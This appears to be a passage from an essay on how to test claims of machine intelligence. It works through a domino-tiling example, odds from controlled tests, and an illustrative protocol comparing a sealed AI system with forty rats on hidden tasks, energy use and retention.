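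He illustrates the difference between methods with a chessboard missing two opposite corners. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. A person might notice that each domino covers one square of each colour, but the missing corners were the same colour, which leaves unequal numbers of squares in the two colours. Both methods give the right answer, but a tester could tell them apart by asking about a much larger board, where trying every arrangement would take far too long.

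Passing a test is still evidence of real understanding, and controls make that evidence stronger. Suppose a machine that really understands hidden objects passes a test 90% of the time, and one that uses a shortcut passes 30% of the time. A pass then triples the odds that the machine really understands them (90 / 30 = 3), which raises an even chance to 75%. If a better control cuts the shortcut's success rate to 5%, a pass multiplies the odds by 18 and raises an even chance to about 95%.

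### An illustrative test of a "rat-level" claim

The protocol below is illustrative, including its numbers, and nobody has run it. It assumes that a company claims to have built a machine with a rat's general reasoning.

1. **Sealing the machine.** The company hands over the finished system, including its harness, and declares what it trained on. Earlier training is allowed, since rats inherit a great deal as well. From then on the machine may change its own weights or keep its own notes, but no engineer may retrain it, adjust its prompts or reset it between tasks.
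2. **Hidden tasks.** An independent laboratory then designs 24 tasks in six families: detours, hidden food, changing rules, remembered places, waiting for a larger reward, and simple latches. Each has an easier twin that needs the same movements without the reasoning. The machine controls a small robot, and the experimenters clean the arena so that scent gives nothing away.
3. **Live rats.** Forty rats do the same tasks in the same order, one task a week, under the usual welfare rules. *The Relativity of AGI* objects that "human" is a poor reference point because people differ so much in culture and schooling. Rats differ too, and a rat raised alone in a bare cage may learn worse than one raised in company, so the laboratory reports the animals' breed, age and housing.
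4. **Equal experience.** The machine gets as many attempts at each task as the rats do, for example 60, and no practice in between.
5. **Measured energy.** A rat's whole body runs on roughly two watts, so in 24 weeks it uses about 8 kilowatt-hours. That would power one H100 chip, at 700 watts, for less than 12 hours.
6. **Retention.** After the last task, rats and machine return to the earliest ones without warning.

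The energy figure is relevant to a commenter's suggestion in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) that a machine should be compared with a person who uses the same amount of energy and space. Requiring strict equality would disqualify almost any current system, however well it reasoned. It would be more informative to report the machine's energy use alongside the claimed level. For example, a company could say that its machine reaches rat level at 1,000 times a rat's energy use, which is two kilowatts, or nearly three H100s running continuously.

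The laboratory could score the machine by counting the tasks on which it learns faster than the slowest quarter of the rats. A typical rat would do this on three-quarters of the 24 tasks, or 18, so a pass mark of 18 would fail many real rats. A mark of 15 is fairer, because about 95% of typical rats would reach it if results on different tasks were independent. But a rat that does well on one task tends to do well on others, so the laboratory should adjust the mark to fit its 40 rats' actual scores.

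Retention needs its own measure. If an animal takes T₁ attempts to learn a task and T₂ to relearn it months later, then

savings = (T₁ − T₂) / T₁.

A rat that needed 40 attempts at first and 10 the second time has savings of 75%, while a machine that needed 40 both times has savings of zero, even if it did well at first.

The company and the laboratory should agree before the test on which results would refute the claim. These would be reasonable choices:

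- The machine passes fewer than 15 tasks, or fails every task in a family that most of the rats can do.
- It does well, but so does a program with no learning, such as one that steers towards patches of colour.
- Its success disappears when the experimenters change something irrelevant, such as the colour of the walls, and the rats' success doesn't.
- Its savings are close to zero and the rats' are not.
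- A far weaker model in the same harness does about as well.
- It fails a second set of tasks that another laboratory writes after the first results are public.

If the machine failed both a task and its easier version, the laboratory would need to repair the robot or replace the task before drawing a conclusion. A language model that could also prove theorems would still count as having a rat's general reasoning if it learned the tasks within the same 60 attempts and remembered them months later.
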